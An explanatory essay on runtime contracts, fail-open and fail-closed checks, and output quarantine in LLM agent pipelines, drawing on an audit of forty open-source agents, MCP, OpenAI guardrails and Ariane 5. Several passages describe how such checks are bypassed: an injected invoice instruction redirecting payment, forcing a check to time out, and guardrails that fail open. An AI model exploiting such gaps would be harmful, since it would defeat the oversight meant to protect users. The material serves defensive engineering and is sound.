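# Runtime contracts and output quarantine in multi-component AI agent pipelines

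## Contracts, runtime checks and the possible responses to a failed check

An AI agent pipeline is a program that passes work through a series of components, at least one of which is a call to a large language model (a system that answers requests in text). The other components may be tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, more models, or conventional code. The consumer of a component's output is the program, model or person that receives it and acts on it. A runtime contract is a set of conditions the output must meet before a consumer relies on it, and a check compares the output with the contract while the pipeline runs. If the output fails the check, one option is output quarantine, which means holding the output where no consumer can use it until a person or a program releases, repairs or discards it.

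An office might pay its suppliers through an agent that reads each invoice and passes a vendor, a currency and a total to a payment tool, which sends the money. The first clause of the contract requires the total to equal the sum of the invoice's lines, and the second requires the vendor to be on the office's approved list. A conventional parser reads the lines from the table on the invoice so that the check can compare their sum with the agent's total.

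### Design by contract

Computer scientists write such a contract as a triple, {P} C {Q}. If the precondition P holds before the command C runs, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes. Tony Hoare published the idea in 1969, after related work by Robert Floyd, as a way to prove programs correct. In the office, C is the call to the agent, P might require a legible invoice with at least one line, and Q is:

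total = line₁ + line₂ + … + lineₙ, and vendor ∈ approved list

Where P is false the triple promises nothing. If someone uploads a holiday photograph, any total at all is consistent with the contract.

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned this proof technique into a way of writing software. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses a Paris courier as an example. The client must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kg and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation to a client whose package is too heavy. The precondition protects the supplier of a service, and the postcondition protects the client.

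Meyer's scheme also has invariants, which go back to a 1972 paper by Hoare. An invariant is a condition on an object that must hold whenever a client can observe the object, although a routine (a function or procedure) may break it temporarily while it runs. The Eiffel tutorial, *ET*, gives the example of a bank account whose balance must equal the total of its deposits. The office's payment ledger needs an invariant that no invoice number appears twice. Without it, the agent could read a duplicate invoice correctly, satisfy both clauses of the postcondition, and still cause the office to pay the same bill again.

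A contract also determines which side has the bug when a check fails. A broken precondition is a bug in the client, while a broken postcondition or invariant is a bug in the supplier. Meyer concludes that the two sides should not both test the same condition. Either it belongs in the precondition and the client guarantees it, or the routine handles the case itself. Checking everything everywhere only adds code, which has bugs of its own. Eiffel lets developers switch the checks off when they release a program, on the reasoning that a correct program never violates its contracts, so the checks make no difference.

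The tutorial limits this reasoning to contracts between two software modules. Contracts are the wrong tool for mistaken input from a human user or an external device, which a program should expect and handle with ordinary conditional code.

### After a violation: Eiffel and C++26

Meyer distinguishes a failure from an exception. A routine fails when it cannot fulfil its contract. An exception occurs when one strategy for fulfilling the contract has not worked, though another might. The routine can then restore its objects to a consistent state and either try again or report failure to its caller, which has the same two options. In Meyer's example of retrying, a routine asks a user for a whole number, asks again if the answer is something else, and fails after five bad answers. If no caller further up is written to recover, the program halts and prints a history of what went wrong. Meyer also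 allows for a rare false alarm, such as a signal that the user has resized a window, after which the routine carries on.

The rule forbids a routine to fail its contract and then return as though it had succeeded. Eiffel's tutorial calls this "the worst possible way to handle an exception". Meyer found an example in a textbook, where a square-root routine given a negative number printed a message and returned normally. A routine's contract may, however, require less. One routine in the tutorial must either read a character or set a flag named "failed". Setting the flag fulfils the contract, because the contract makes clear that callers must check it.

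Eiffel's retry runs the original code again. Brian Randell's recovery blocks, published in 1975, instead restore the system's earlier state and run an alternative implementation. Meyer thought restoring the state was impractical wherever efficiency matters. In *Exceptions for Dependability*, Sekerinski formally describes repeated attempts and recovery blocks, as well as patterns such as flagging, rollback and degraded service.

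Much infrastructure software is written in C++, which has been late to adopt contracts. Its standards committee planned them for C++20 and then removed them, according to Modernes C++'s *Contracts in C++26*. The *Evaluation* section of the current working draft defines four ways to treat a contract. Under "ignore", the program does not evaluate the condition. Under "observe", it evaluates the condition and, on a violation, calls a handler that can log the event, then continues. Under "enforce", it calls the handler and then terminates, unless the handler throws an exception. Under "quick-enforce", it terminates immediately without calling the handler. The draft recommends "enforce" as the default but leaves the choice to the compiler and its settings.

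*Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues, 2026) objects to that last provision because nobody reading the source code can tell whether a given contract does anything. For critical conditions, programmers end up writing the test twice, once as a contract and once as an ordinary conditional, and the two copies drift apart. The first international approval ballot on C++26 failed, mainly over contracts. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that in November the committee voted 111 to 9 to reissue the standard with contracts still in it and with a new label that marks an individual contract as always enforced. A second ballot is to follow. For the office, a vendor check that a build setting can reduce to "ignore" is a weak financial control.

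### Why a model call differs from ordinary code

A conventional routine's code fixes its behaviour, so once someone has tested or verified the code, callers need not check each result. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is not true of a model call. It writes the call as C = M(π(x)), where the program puts its current state x into a prompt template π and the model M answers. Nothing in the code fixes what M returns. The answer varies between runs, and text inside x can steer it, including text that an attacker wrote. Testing can sample this behaviour but cannot establish it, so callers can rely on the postcondition only where the surrounding program checks it. The paper's audit of forty open-source agent systems found 63% of the expected constraints unmet.

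Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how firmly the program enforces them. A "prompt-only" constraint is just a request in the prompt, such as telling the agent to accept only approved vendors. With a "code-checked" constraint, the program looks the vendor up and rejects or repairs a bad value. A "capability-bound" constraint gives the model no way to violate it. For example, the payment tool might accept only the internal numbers of approved vendors, so that no reply can name any other vendor. Weng and colleagues say a code-checked constraint fails only through a bug in the check. This slightly overstates its reliability, because a check without a bug can still work from incomplete data.

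Meyer's assignment of fault also needs adjusting. A wrong total is formally the supplier's breach, but the model has no faulty line for a programmer to correct. By the Eiffel tutorial's distinction, a model's reply is more like user input than a routine's result, because errors are normal and the program must always be ready for them, so the checks must stay on after release.

A failed check on a model's output allows a wider choice of responses than a contract violation in ordinary code. In ordinary code, a violation means there is a bug, which makes the rest of the program's state suspect too. The D Language Foundation's *Contract Programming*, part of the D language specification, specifies that a program enters an undefined state whenever a contract is not true, so terminating the program is sensible. But a wrong total from a model gives no reason to doubt the ledger or the next invoice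 in the queue, so milder responses are reasonable.

### Eight responses to one invoice

Suppose an invoice's table lists 400, 250 and 90 euros. The check adds these to get 740, but the agent returns a total of 810, so the verdict is "fail". The supplier has also charged 70 euros for delivery, in a line below the table that the parser does not read. The agent's total is therefore correct, and the check has stopped a good output, which is called a false block. The verdict shows only that the two totals differ, not which one is wrong.

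| Response | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the run; no supplier gets paid until someone restarts it |
| Quarantine | Holds this invoice, with the reply and the failed clause, and moves on to the next |
| Retry | Asks the agent again, with or without the error message |
| Repair | Changes 810 to 740 and pays that |
| Substitute | Discards the reply and uses an answer from another source, or a preset default |
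| Pass with a warning | Pays 810 and records the mismatch |
| Ask a person | Shows a clerk the invoice and both figures, and waits |
| Ignore | Pays 810 and records nothing |

Ignoring the verdict happens to give the correct payment here, while repair, which looks more careful, underpays the supplier by 70 euros. Repair assumes that the office knows which of the two numbers is wrong. The repaired output also satisfies the contract, so no later check of the same clause will catch the error. Repair is safer where the contract allows only one correction, such as changing "eur" to "EUR".

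Retrying has a similar weakness. If the pipeline tells the agent that the lines sum to 740, the easiest reply that will pass is 740. The agent then abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, and a false block has become a miss, a bad output that the check lets through. A retry without the message avoids that pressure but has a cost of its own, because each new attempt is also a new chance for a bad reply to slip past. Let b be the share of replies that are bad, m the share of bad replies that the check misses, and f the share of good replies that it blocks. With a single attempt, the office pays a wrong amount on a fraction bm of its invoices. If it retries until something passes, and the attempts are independent, the fraction becomes

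bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

With b = 0.2, m = 0.1 and f = 0, wrong payments rise from 2% to about 2.4%, and the 18% of invoices that the check would have stopped all get through. Many offices would accept that trade-off. But the independence assumption is doubtful, since a model that misreads a smudged digit once will probably misread it again.

The value of substitution depends on the substitute. A second model from another developer may supply real evidence. A preset default, such as a total of zero, has the right format but is harmless only if the consumer treats it as "do not pay yet"; a payment tool that records the invoice as settled has done damage. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a contract layer for model calls that retries with the accumulated error messages and, if the output still fails, can return either a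 safe default or the raw output. Its stated aim is that a failed contract never stops the system from operating, which is nearly the opposite of Meyer's rule. Returning the raw output may suit a chat assistant whose user can judge the answer, but a payment tool would receive 810, or 8,100, with nothing to mark it as unverified.

Passing the output on with a warning has the same problem. It works when the consumer reads the warning and can act on it, as callers do with the "failed" flag in the Eiffel tutorial. The office's payment tool takes a vendor, a currency and a total, and has no field for a warning. A warning in a log file may help an accountant next month, but the tool will already have made the payment.

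Stopping the pipeline and quarantining the output both hold back the payment, but a stop delays every supplier in the queue because of one delivery charge. Quarantine delays only one supplier, provided that the invoices do not depend on each other and that someone eventually clears the held invoices. Asking a person usually includes a quarantine, because the pipeline has to keep the output somewhere while the clerk looks at it. This response is the most likely to find the 70 euros, since the clerk can see the whole page, but it takes the clerk's time and loses most of its value if the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen.

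A pipeline quarantines an individual output when it fails a check, but isolates a component by barring all of its output from determining actions, whether or not the output passes. For example, an invoice might include a small-print instruction to send the money to a new bank account. The vendor is on the approved list and the sum is correct, so the check passes and nothing is quarantined. In an isolated design, the agent that read the invoice cannot choose the account, because the payment tool takes the number from the office's own vendor records. The attacker can still make the agent misreport the total, so the arithmetic check remains useful.

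### When there is no verdict

A check may also crash, exceed its time limit or lack the information to decide. In the office, the server that holds the approved list might not respond. The check then has a third result, "no verdict", which calls for a separate decision because it is evidence about the check rather than the output. Running the lookup again might well help, but asking the agent to read the invoice again would be pointless, since nobody has found anything wrong with its reply.

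If the lookup still does not respond, the office can fail closed by blocking the payment or fail open by letting it through. It can also fail stale by continuing to use the last output known to be valid. That may suit a configuration file that changes slowly, but not an invoice, because the office would pay last month's bill again. These terms apply when the check gives no result, not when it returns "fail". A pipeline can block every output that fails the check and still fail open when the check crashes. Programmers sometimes cause this unintentionally by wrapping the check in an error handler that returns "pass".

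The C++26 draft treats an exception thrown while evaluating a contract condition as a contract violation, just like a false result. The program then normally terminates under "enforce" (failing closed) and continues under "observe" (failing open). To distinguish a broken check from a broken contract, developers have to write a handler that inspects the exception.

### Fail-safe defaults and their cost

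The classic argument for failing closed comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to allow access, which may go unseen in normal use.

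The approved list follows this principle. If a software fault empties the list, the office pays nobody and learns of the problem when suppliers complain. If the office kept a list of known fraudsters instead, an empty list would let every payment through, and the fault could go unnoticed because no fraudster would report it. The principle also applies to missing verdicts, because an attacker may be able to cause them. If the check fails open after ten seconds, an attacker could bypass it by submitting an invoice too long to check in that time, such as one with a hundred thousand lines.

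When a check that fails closed goes down, everything that depends on it goes down too. On June 12, 2025, a policy change containing blank fields entered the databases behind Service Control, the Google Cloud program that checks requests against policies and quotas. The data reached every region within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly on the blank fields, according to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes. Nothing was wrong with the customers' requests. Google's remedy was to make the check fail open, so that Service Control can go on serving requests when a check fails. ebellani, who quotes this remedy in *Google Cloud's outage should not have happened*, thinks it misses the point, because the underlying fault was a database that allowed a blank where the code did not expect one. A contract on the policy data could have rejected the bad change, but the check would still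 need a rule for what happens when it crashes for some other reason. Failing open seems a fair choice for quotas, where some customers may exceed their limits for an hour, but on a payment check it could send money to a stranger.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, goes further and questions whether refusal is safe once software controls physical things. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information, where a failed request leaves someone no worse off. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters repeatedly rebooted to restore it, eventually leaving residents without heat for a freezing week. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX could not override software that was acting on faulty sensor data. Massacci stretches the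 term by describing this as a denied access request, but the objection holds without that description, because blocking is a safe default only if the blocked state is safe.

The harm done when the office's vendor check fails closed depends partly on when invoices are due. An unpaid invoice does no harm on the day it arrives, so blocking payments overnight because the vendor list is unavailable matters little. If the list is still unavailable when the electricity bill falls due, the office needs a clerk with the authority to pay it by hand.

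## Forty open-source agent systems: how programs handle invalid model replies

Weng and colleagues audited forty popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to learn how their developers chose to handle failed checks and missing verdicts. Each system has more than 5,000 stars on GitHub, and together they contain 13.4 million lines of code. The researchers excluded plain chatbots, demos and frameworks that do not come with a concrete agent.

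The study's unit of analysis is the call site, a point where a program prompts a model and uses the answer. The forty systems have 496 call sites. One reply can contain several results with different uses, so the researchers split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where each one goes. Of these outputs, 48% reach control flow or execution, meaning they decide which operation runs next or run as code. Within that group, 73% are used only by the program or another model, so no person would see a warning attached to them.

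### Deriving the contract without the code

Reading a program's code shows which checks the developers wrote, but not which ones they forgot. Weng and colleagues therefore reconstructed two contracts for each call site and compared them. They did this with four AI agents that worked in separate contexts.

The first agent reads the call site and describes what the call receives, what it must return and where the result goes next. This description must remain true even if someone replaces the prompt format, the parser and the error handling. The second agent receives only the description, not the code. It works out how the call could go wrong and proposes constraints to prevent that. A constraint enters the expected contract only if a concrete counterexample shows the failure that would occur without it, it rejects no legitimate reply, and the other constraints do not already imply it.

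The third agent receives only the code and lists every constraint the program enforces. The fourth compares the two contracts and marks each expected constraint as satisfied, partial, misplaced, missing or conflicting. "Conflicting" means the program permits what the constraint forbids.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. Two labelled items independently, and the third settled the 604 disagreements. Those who reviewed the expected contracts could not see the code either. Their agreement on these contracts was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, but 0.60 by the more familiar Cohen's kappa. On whether the job descriptions were free of implementation details, kappa was only 0.33. Weng and colleagues explain that the reviewers approved nearly everything, which can lower kappa even when people rarely disagree. This weakness of kappa is well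 known, but the high approval rate also means there were few bad items to test whether the reviewers would recognise the same ones.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

The audit grades each constraint on the three levels of assurance, which from weakest to strongest are prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. TradingAgents, a financial trading system, has a prompt-only constraint. Its prompt requests at most eight indicators with exact names from the market analyst, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. UFO, an agent that operates Windows, has a code-checked constraint because its code validates replies against a data type. TradingAgents also has a capability-bound constraint, since it gives one analyst access to only four tools and that analyst's replies cannot call any others.

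The programs use code to check 97% of the postconditions they implement for model replies, but 72% of the postconditions that the job requires are unmet. Often a check exists but covers too little. For example, a program may confirm that a reply parses without confirming that the tool it names is one the program offered. Across postconditions, preconditions and prompt constraints, 63% are unmet, made up of 39% partial, 15% missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced, meaning that the program enforces them too late or too weakly.

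At 82% of call sites, code checks run both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% of sites satisfy their whole expected contract. Weng and colleagues call this difference their central result. The 5.3% is less surprising given that the median contract for a single role has four constraints. If each had an independent 37% chance of being satisfied, all four would hold only about 2% of the time (0.37⁴). So the 5.3% is largely the 63% gap rate measured against a stricter standard. The 82% is more useful to anyone auditing an agent, because it shows that having checks is little evidence that they are adequate.

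Of the eight responses to the office's invoice, developers mostly write repair and retry. After a reply arrives, the most common mechanisms extract the usable part of it (557 constraints) or handle errors, often by retrying (479). Checks against an allow-list or a permitted range are much rarer (114). Another 185 constraints hold an output for approval before use, as when the coding agent Cline asks its user to approve a tool call. Repair and retry both help when a reply wraps good data in stray text, but an office that used only these two would pay the vendor named in the reply without checking whether that vendor was approved.

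Developers also don't protect the riskier outputs much better. The gap rate is 61% at call sites whose outputs reach control flow or execution and 66% at the others. Where the expected contract requires a capability-bound constraint, only 25% of implementations provide one, while 40% use a code check and 8% rely on the prompt. Designs such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted output from choosing actions, start from the capability boundary that most of these implementations lack.

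### Gemini CLI, Skyvern and STORM

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer. Before a tool call goes ahead, a model judges it against a security policy and picks one of three verdicts: "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request fails, the enforcer returns "allow". Weng and colleagues counted six return paths in the enforcer, five of which allow the call.

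Two later guards would fail closed if a checker threw an error, but they never act because the enforcer has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow". Later components then can't distinguish a call that passed from one that was never judged. "No verdict" therefore needs its own value that survives until it reaches the component that decides. The enforcer could reasonably have returned "ask the user" in these cases, since it already supported that response.

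Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, does not enforce its own policy checks. Its policy engine judges each browser action, and in the audit's tests it correctly denied the click in every run. But the code that dispatches browser actions never reads the decision, so the action goes ahead, much as a program continues after a failed check under the "observe" setting in C++26. Testing the policy engine alone would not reveal this fault, because it appears only when a test follows a denied action through to the browser.

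STORM writes Wikipedia-style articles on a topic that the user supplies. It first asks a model whether the topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason. The program rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise. A lowercase "no" therefore counts as approval, as does a refusal to discuss the topic.

The same function rejects the topic if the model call throws an exception, so STORM fails closed when it gets no reply but fails open when the reply has an unexpected form. Its developers could make both cases fail closed by testing for "Yes." and rejecting everything else, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. This would block some acceptable topics because the model wrote "yes" or "Certainly", but asking it again would probably recover most of them with little extra computation.

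### How much fail-open handling matters

The audit found 146 gaps from fail-open handling, spread over 30 of the 40 systems. These gaps account for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts. To learn which gaps could do harm, Weng and colleagues looked for attack paths, along which a bad value travels from the model's reply to a consumer that acts on it. The bad value may come from an attacker who controls something the model reads, or from a model error. Of the 1,697 gaps of all kinds, 290 affect an output with such a path. Enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow the path for 114 of these, while for the other 176 the missing constraint is unrelated to the harm.

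The table gives the five most relevant patterns. An "unvalidated action" is one that the program runs without checking that it is among the actions offered. A "path-dependent check" runs on the program's main path but is missing from at least one other path.

| Gap pattern | Gaps | Systems | Gaps on an output with an attack path | Constraint would break the path | Constraint would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
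| Unchecked content | 253 | 34 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| Partial format check | 249 | 32 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 30 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | 28 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 23 |

Only one fail-open gap lay on an attack path itself, compared with 23 unvalidated actions. One likely reason is that failing open does harm only when the check gives no verdict and the output is bad. Suppose the office's check misses 10% of bad replies and gives no verdict 1% of the time, at random. Failing open raises the share of bad replies that get through from 10% to 10.9%. With no action check, all of them get through. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool outside its list of candidates in all five test runs, with no attacker involved. The model had invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full tool catalogue.

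This arithmetic does not hold if an attacker can make the check time out at will.

The audit's count of one gap on an attack path may understate the danger of this pattern, because the screening rules excluded any fault that requires a non-default configuration. That appears to cover the Gemini CLI enforcer, which users have to switch on. The rules also excluded faults in parsing or retry code that all outputs share. The count of 146 probably overstates how often these agents fail open by letting an action through, because the category covers any program that replaces an invalid reply with a default, whatever the default is. For example, JARVIS treats a reply without a "yes" as a decision to call no tool, which is a gap in the contract but closer to failing closed.

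This evidence suggests that a developer with limited time should first make the program reject any action it did not offer the model. Safety and security checks should come next, because attackers have a reason to break them.

### What the fixes achieved

The 114 gaps on attack paths come from 60 distinct faults, of which 38 triggered when Weng and colleagues tested them. They patched each of the 38 with 1 to 366 lines of code that enforce the missing constraint. Every patch stopped the original test case, and 23 also left no variant or neighbouring path open. Most of the other 15 faults need something that a small patch cannot supply, such as a judgment about meaning or a sandbox with a hard boundary. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less reliable. The researchers tried it on three faults, two of which had an effect without the label, and the label removed the effect in only one.

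Stricter checks usually block some valid replies, and the audit does not measure how often the patches do so. Existing unit tests could run offline for 19 of the patched faults, and all passed. This suggests that the patches did not badly disturb normal behaviour, but unit tests do not measure the rate of false blocks.

In 15 of the 22 faults that did not trigger, the model or a safety mechanism in the service that ran it prevented the bad value. Replacing the model could remove that protection even if the program stayed the same. The tests used one substitute model rather than each system's default, so they cannot show how often users would encounter these faults.

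The comparison depends on reconstructed expected contracts, and other analysts might include different constraints. The agent that derived the contracts and the agent that read the code ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their separate contexts kept them from copying each other, but both could still miss the same things. Reviewers who could not see the code flagged 48 job descriptions as tainted by implementation details, and Weng and colleagues report that excluding them changes the gap rate by less than one percentage point. The sample covers one version of each system and only open-source systems, so closed commercial agents may do better or worse.

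### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Weng and colleagues urge maintainers of agent frameworks to build in safer defaults so that developers do not each have to write every check themselves. The main frameworks now specify some of these defaults.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's program calls them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the version dated 28 July, a tool may publish an output schema, a formal description of the fields and types in its result. The server "must" then return results that fit the schema, and the client "should" validate them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, so a client can comply with MCP without checking anything. The standard also doesn't specify what a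 client should do with a result that fails validation, and neither does Model Context Protocol's working draft of the next version.

Meyer advised against having both sides of a contract test the same condition. There is good reason to depart from that advice in MCP, because the server and the client may belong to different organisations, and the client's developers often cannot inspect the server's code.

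The official Python toolkit handles the server's half of validation by checking a tool's result before it leaves the server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a weather tool is supposed to return temperature, humidity and conditions, but its upstream data source has stopped sending humidity. The toolkit finds the field missing and returns an error instead of an incomplete report. The response to the model indicates that the call failed, while the server's log records the name of the missing field for developers.

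MCP recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again with different arguments. This works when the model has put a date in the wrong format, but it cannot restore the humidity reading, because no arguments will make the data source send it. In *MCP Output Schema Error?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Mercer sensibly advises against retrying the same call after a schema mismatch and recommends repairing the server or adapter that changed the result.

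Validation can also be skipped by accident. If a tool returns an object whose class lacks type annotations, the Python toolkit derives no schema and skips validation without warning. A developer can prevent this with a setting that turns the missing schema into an error when the program loads. A version mismatch can cause the opposite problem, where a client rejects a valid result. Output schemas may now describe any JSON value, such as a list or a single number, but according to Model Context Protocol, clients written for earlier versions may reject anything except an object.

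Even when both sides validate, the schema covers only the structured copy of the result, which is meant for the program. The model reads a separate text copy. The Python toolkit normally generates both copies from one value, so they match, but a server that builds them separately could send valid data to the program and different text to the model.

A schema also cannot express every check the office needs. It can require the total to be a number and restrict the vendor to a fixed list, but it cannot add up the lines of an invoice, so totals of 740 and 810 would both pass. The audit found that programs check the form of replies more than their meaning, and this would be equally true of a program that relied on MCP schemas alone.

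### Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, checks inputs and outputs with functions called guardrails. If a guardrail returns "fail", the toolkit throws an exception and halts the run, but this may come too late to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail fails. To make the check finish first, a developer has to turn off parallel running.

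Running a guardrail in parallel with the agent, which is the default, saves time and does little harm if the agent only drafts text. If the agent pays invoices, however, the guardrail's exception could arrive after the money has gone. A gate is a check that can stop an output or action before it takes effect. A parallel guardrail is therefore not a gate for anything the agent does in its first few seconds.

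Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Nothing checks what the agents in between pass to each other unless the developer adds tool guardrails, which run before or after each call to a particular tool. A tool guardrail can allow the call, replace the call or its result with a message and let the run continue, or stop the run. Tool guardrails do not cover the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer, which are among the tools that most need checking. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

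When a guardrail crashes, the SDK throws a different exception from the one for a failed check, and the run stops unless the developer has written code to recover. The developer can therefore tell a broken check from a bad output, which in C++26 takes a custom handler. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to recover by substituting a backup guardrail. If an output guardrail crashed, the program can rerun the check on the saved state without calling the model again, which is the right retry when no check has found fault with the output. A crashed input guardrail requires a new run, which might repeat completed tool calls if the guardrail was running in parallel with the agent.

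OpenAI also publishes a separate library, Guardrails, with the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guardrail that fails to run counts as not triggered, and the program continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode" and calls the strict alternative, which raises an exception, "fail-secure mode". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for a system that refuses by default, so a developer who knows the term from computer security and picks the mode by its name will get the reverse of what they expect.

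Sample code can fail open too. In one example from *Guardrails and human review*, a second model judges whether a user wants help with math homework, and the guardrail blocks the request only if the answer is exactly "true". If the second model returns no answer, the request passes. This is reasonable for a homework filter, but developers copy sample code into programs where failures matter more. For cybersecurity work, the same guide tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

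The SDK also lets developers require human approval for tools that take sensitive actions. The run pauses before such a tool executes, and the program can store the paused run and resume it once someone approves or rejects the action. In effect, this quarantines the proposed action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach their own checks to tool calls through hooks.

In Guardrails AI, an unrelated library, developers choose what happens when each check fails. One option repairs the output by a fixed rule, validates it again, and returns to the model only if the repaired version fails. If this option were used on the office's invoice, a rule that replaced the agent's total with the sum of the parsed lines would produce 740. That total would pass the second validation, so the agent would have no chance to point out the delivery charge.

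## Ariane 5 Flight 501: an error report read as flight data

When a check in Gemini CLI's policy enforcer never produced a verdict, later components received an ordinary "allow". A similar confusion occurred on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The European and French space agencies appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to one number that was too large.

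### From a reused routine to a full swing of the nozzles

An inertial reference unit measured the rocket's attitude (the direction it pointed) and movements, and sent the measurements over a data bus to the on-board computer. The computer steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the on-board computer could switch over immediately if the active unit failed.

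The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including an alignment routine that calibrates the unit on the launch pad and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which let the crew resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

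On Ariane 5 the routine was therefore still running when the following happened, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence:

1. The routine calculated the "horizontal bias", a figure related to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the figure was much higher than the designers expected.
2. The software tried to convert the figure from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion raised an exception, and no code handled it.
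3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern over the data bus, and the on-board computer processed it as flight data.
5. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, air pressure tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

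Engineers omitted the protection deliberately. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of exception and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's.

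### Two faults and two identical units

The first fault was the inertial unit's response to its own error. After any exception, its specification required it to report the failure on the data bus, store the details in memory and shut down its processor. The unit did so, but shutting down was the wrong response because the overflow affected only a calibration figure that nobody needed any more. The board describes both units as "still healthy" when they switched off. A unit cannot restart in flight because recalculating the attitude is too difficult. The board recommended confining exceptions to the task that raises them, where feasible, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

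The second fault was in the interface between the unit and the on-board computer, which treated a diagnostic report as a measurement and steered by it. The computer had some way to detect a failed unit, since the design relied on it to switch to the backup. But the backup had already stopped, and the board's report describes no rule for what to do if both units failed.

Recognising the diagnostic pattern would probably not have saved the rocket. The board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped, and a rocket in flight cannot wait for someone to investigate. The on-board computer could have failed stale by holding the nozzles in their last valid position, but that would have helped only briefly. An agent pipeline can usually take the safer option of waiting. If the office's payment tool detects that it has received an error instead of a total, it can delay the payment.

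The backup did not help because it ran the same code on nearly the same measurements. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that were meant to cover for each other. The probability of losing both units is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If random hardware faults disable each unit on one flight in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both units fail on one flight in a million. But if the flight itself triggers a design error in one unit, the other will almost certainly fail too, so the backup adds almost nothing. According to the board, the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down the faulty unit and switching to the backup makes sense. A backup of a different design can avoid a shared software fault. For an agent, a second copy of the same model with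 the same prompt mainly protects against server failures.

### Would a written contract have prevented the loss?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the accident a "reuse specification error". The conversion worked only if the horizontal bias fitted into 16 bits, but the code did not state this condition. They propose writing it as a precondition:

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

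They think this would "probably" have prevented the crash, and they describe three ways. Testers could have switched the check on and seen it fail. The check could also have stayed on during the flight, although they concede that limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out. Most importantly, reviewers would have compared the precondition with every call to the routine and noticed that Ariane 5 violated it.

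Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputes all three. Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, argues that the engineers might never have written the precondition, because they had already judged an overflow improbable. Reviewers and testers would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to notice the violation, but the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units, so the check would not have run in them.

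Garlington also finds two mistakes in the proposed precondition. The precondition checks an integer, but the exception arose during the conversion from floating point to integer, so the failure would have come before the check. It also sets no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass and cause the same overflow. The second mistake is easy to correct, but it shows that experts can write an incomplete contract even when they know which failure it must prevent.

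Leaving the precondition check on in flight would have changed little, because the software already detected the overflow. The check would have raised an exception a moment earlier, and the specification would still have required the unit to shut down.

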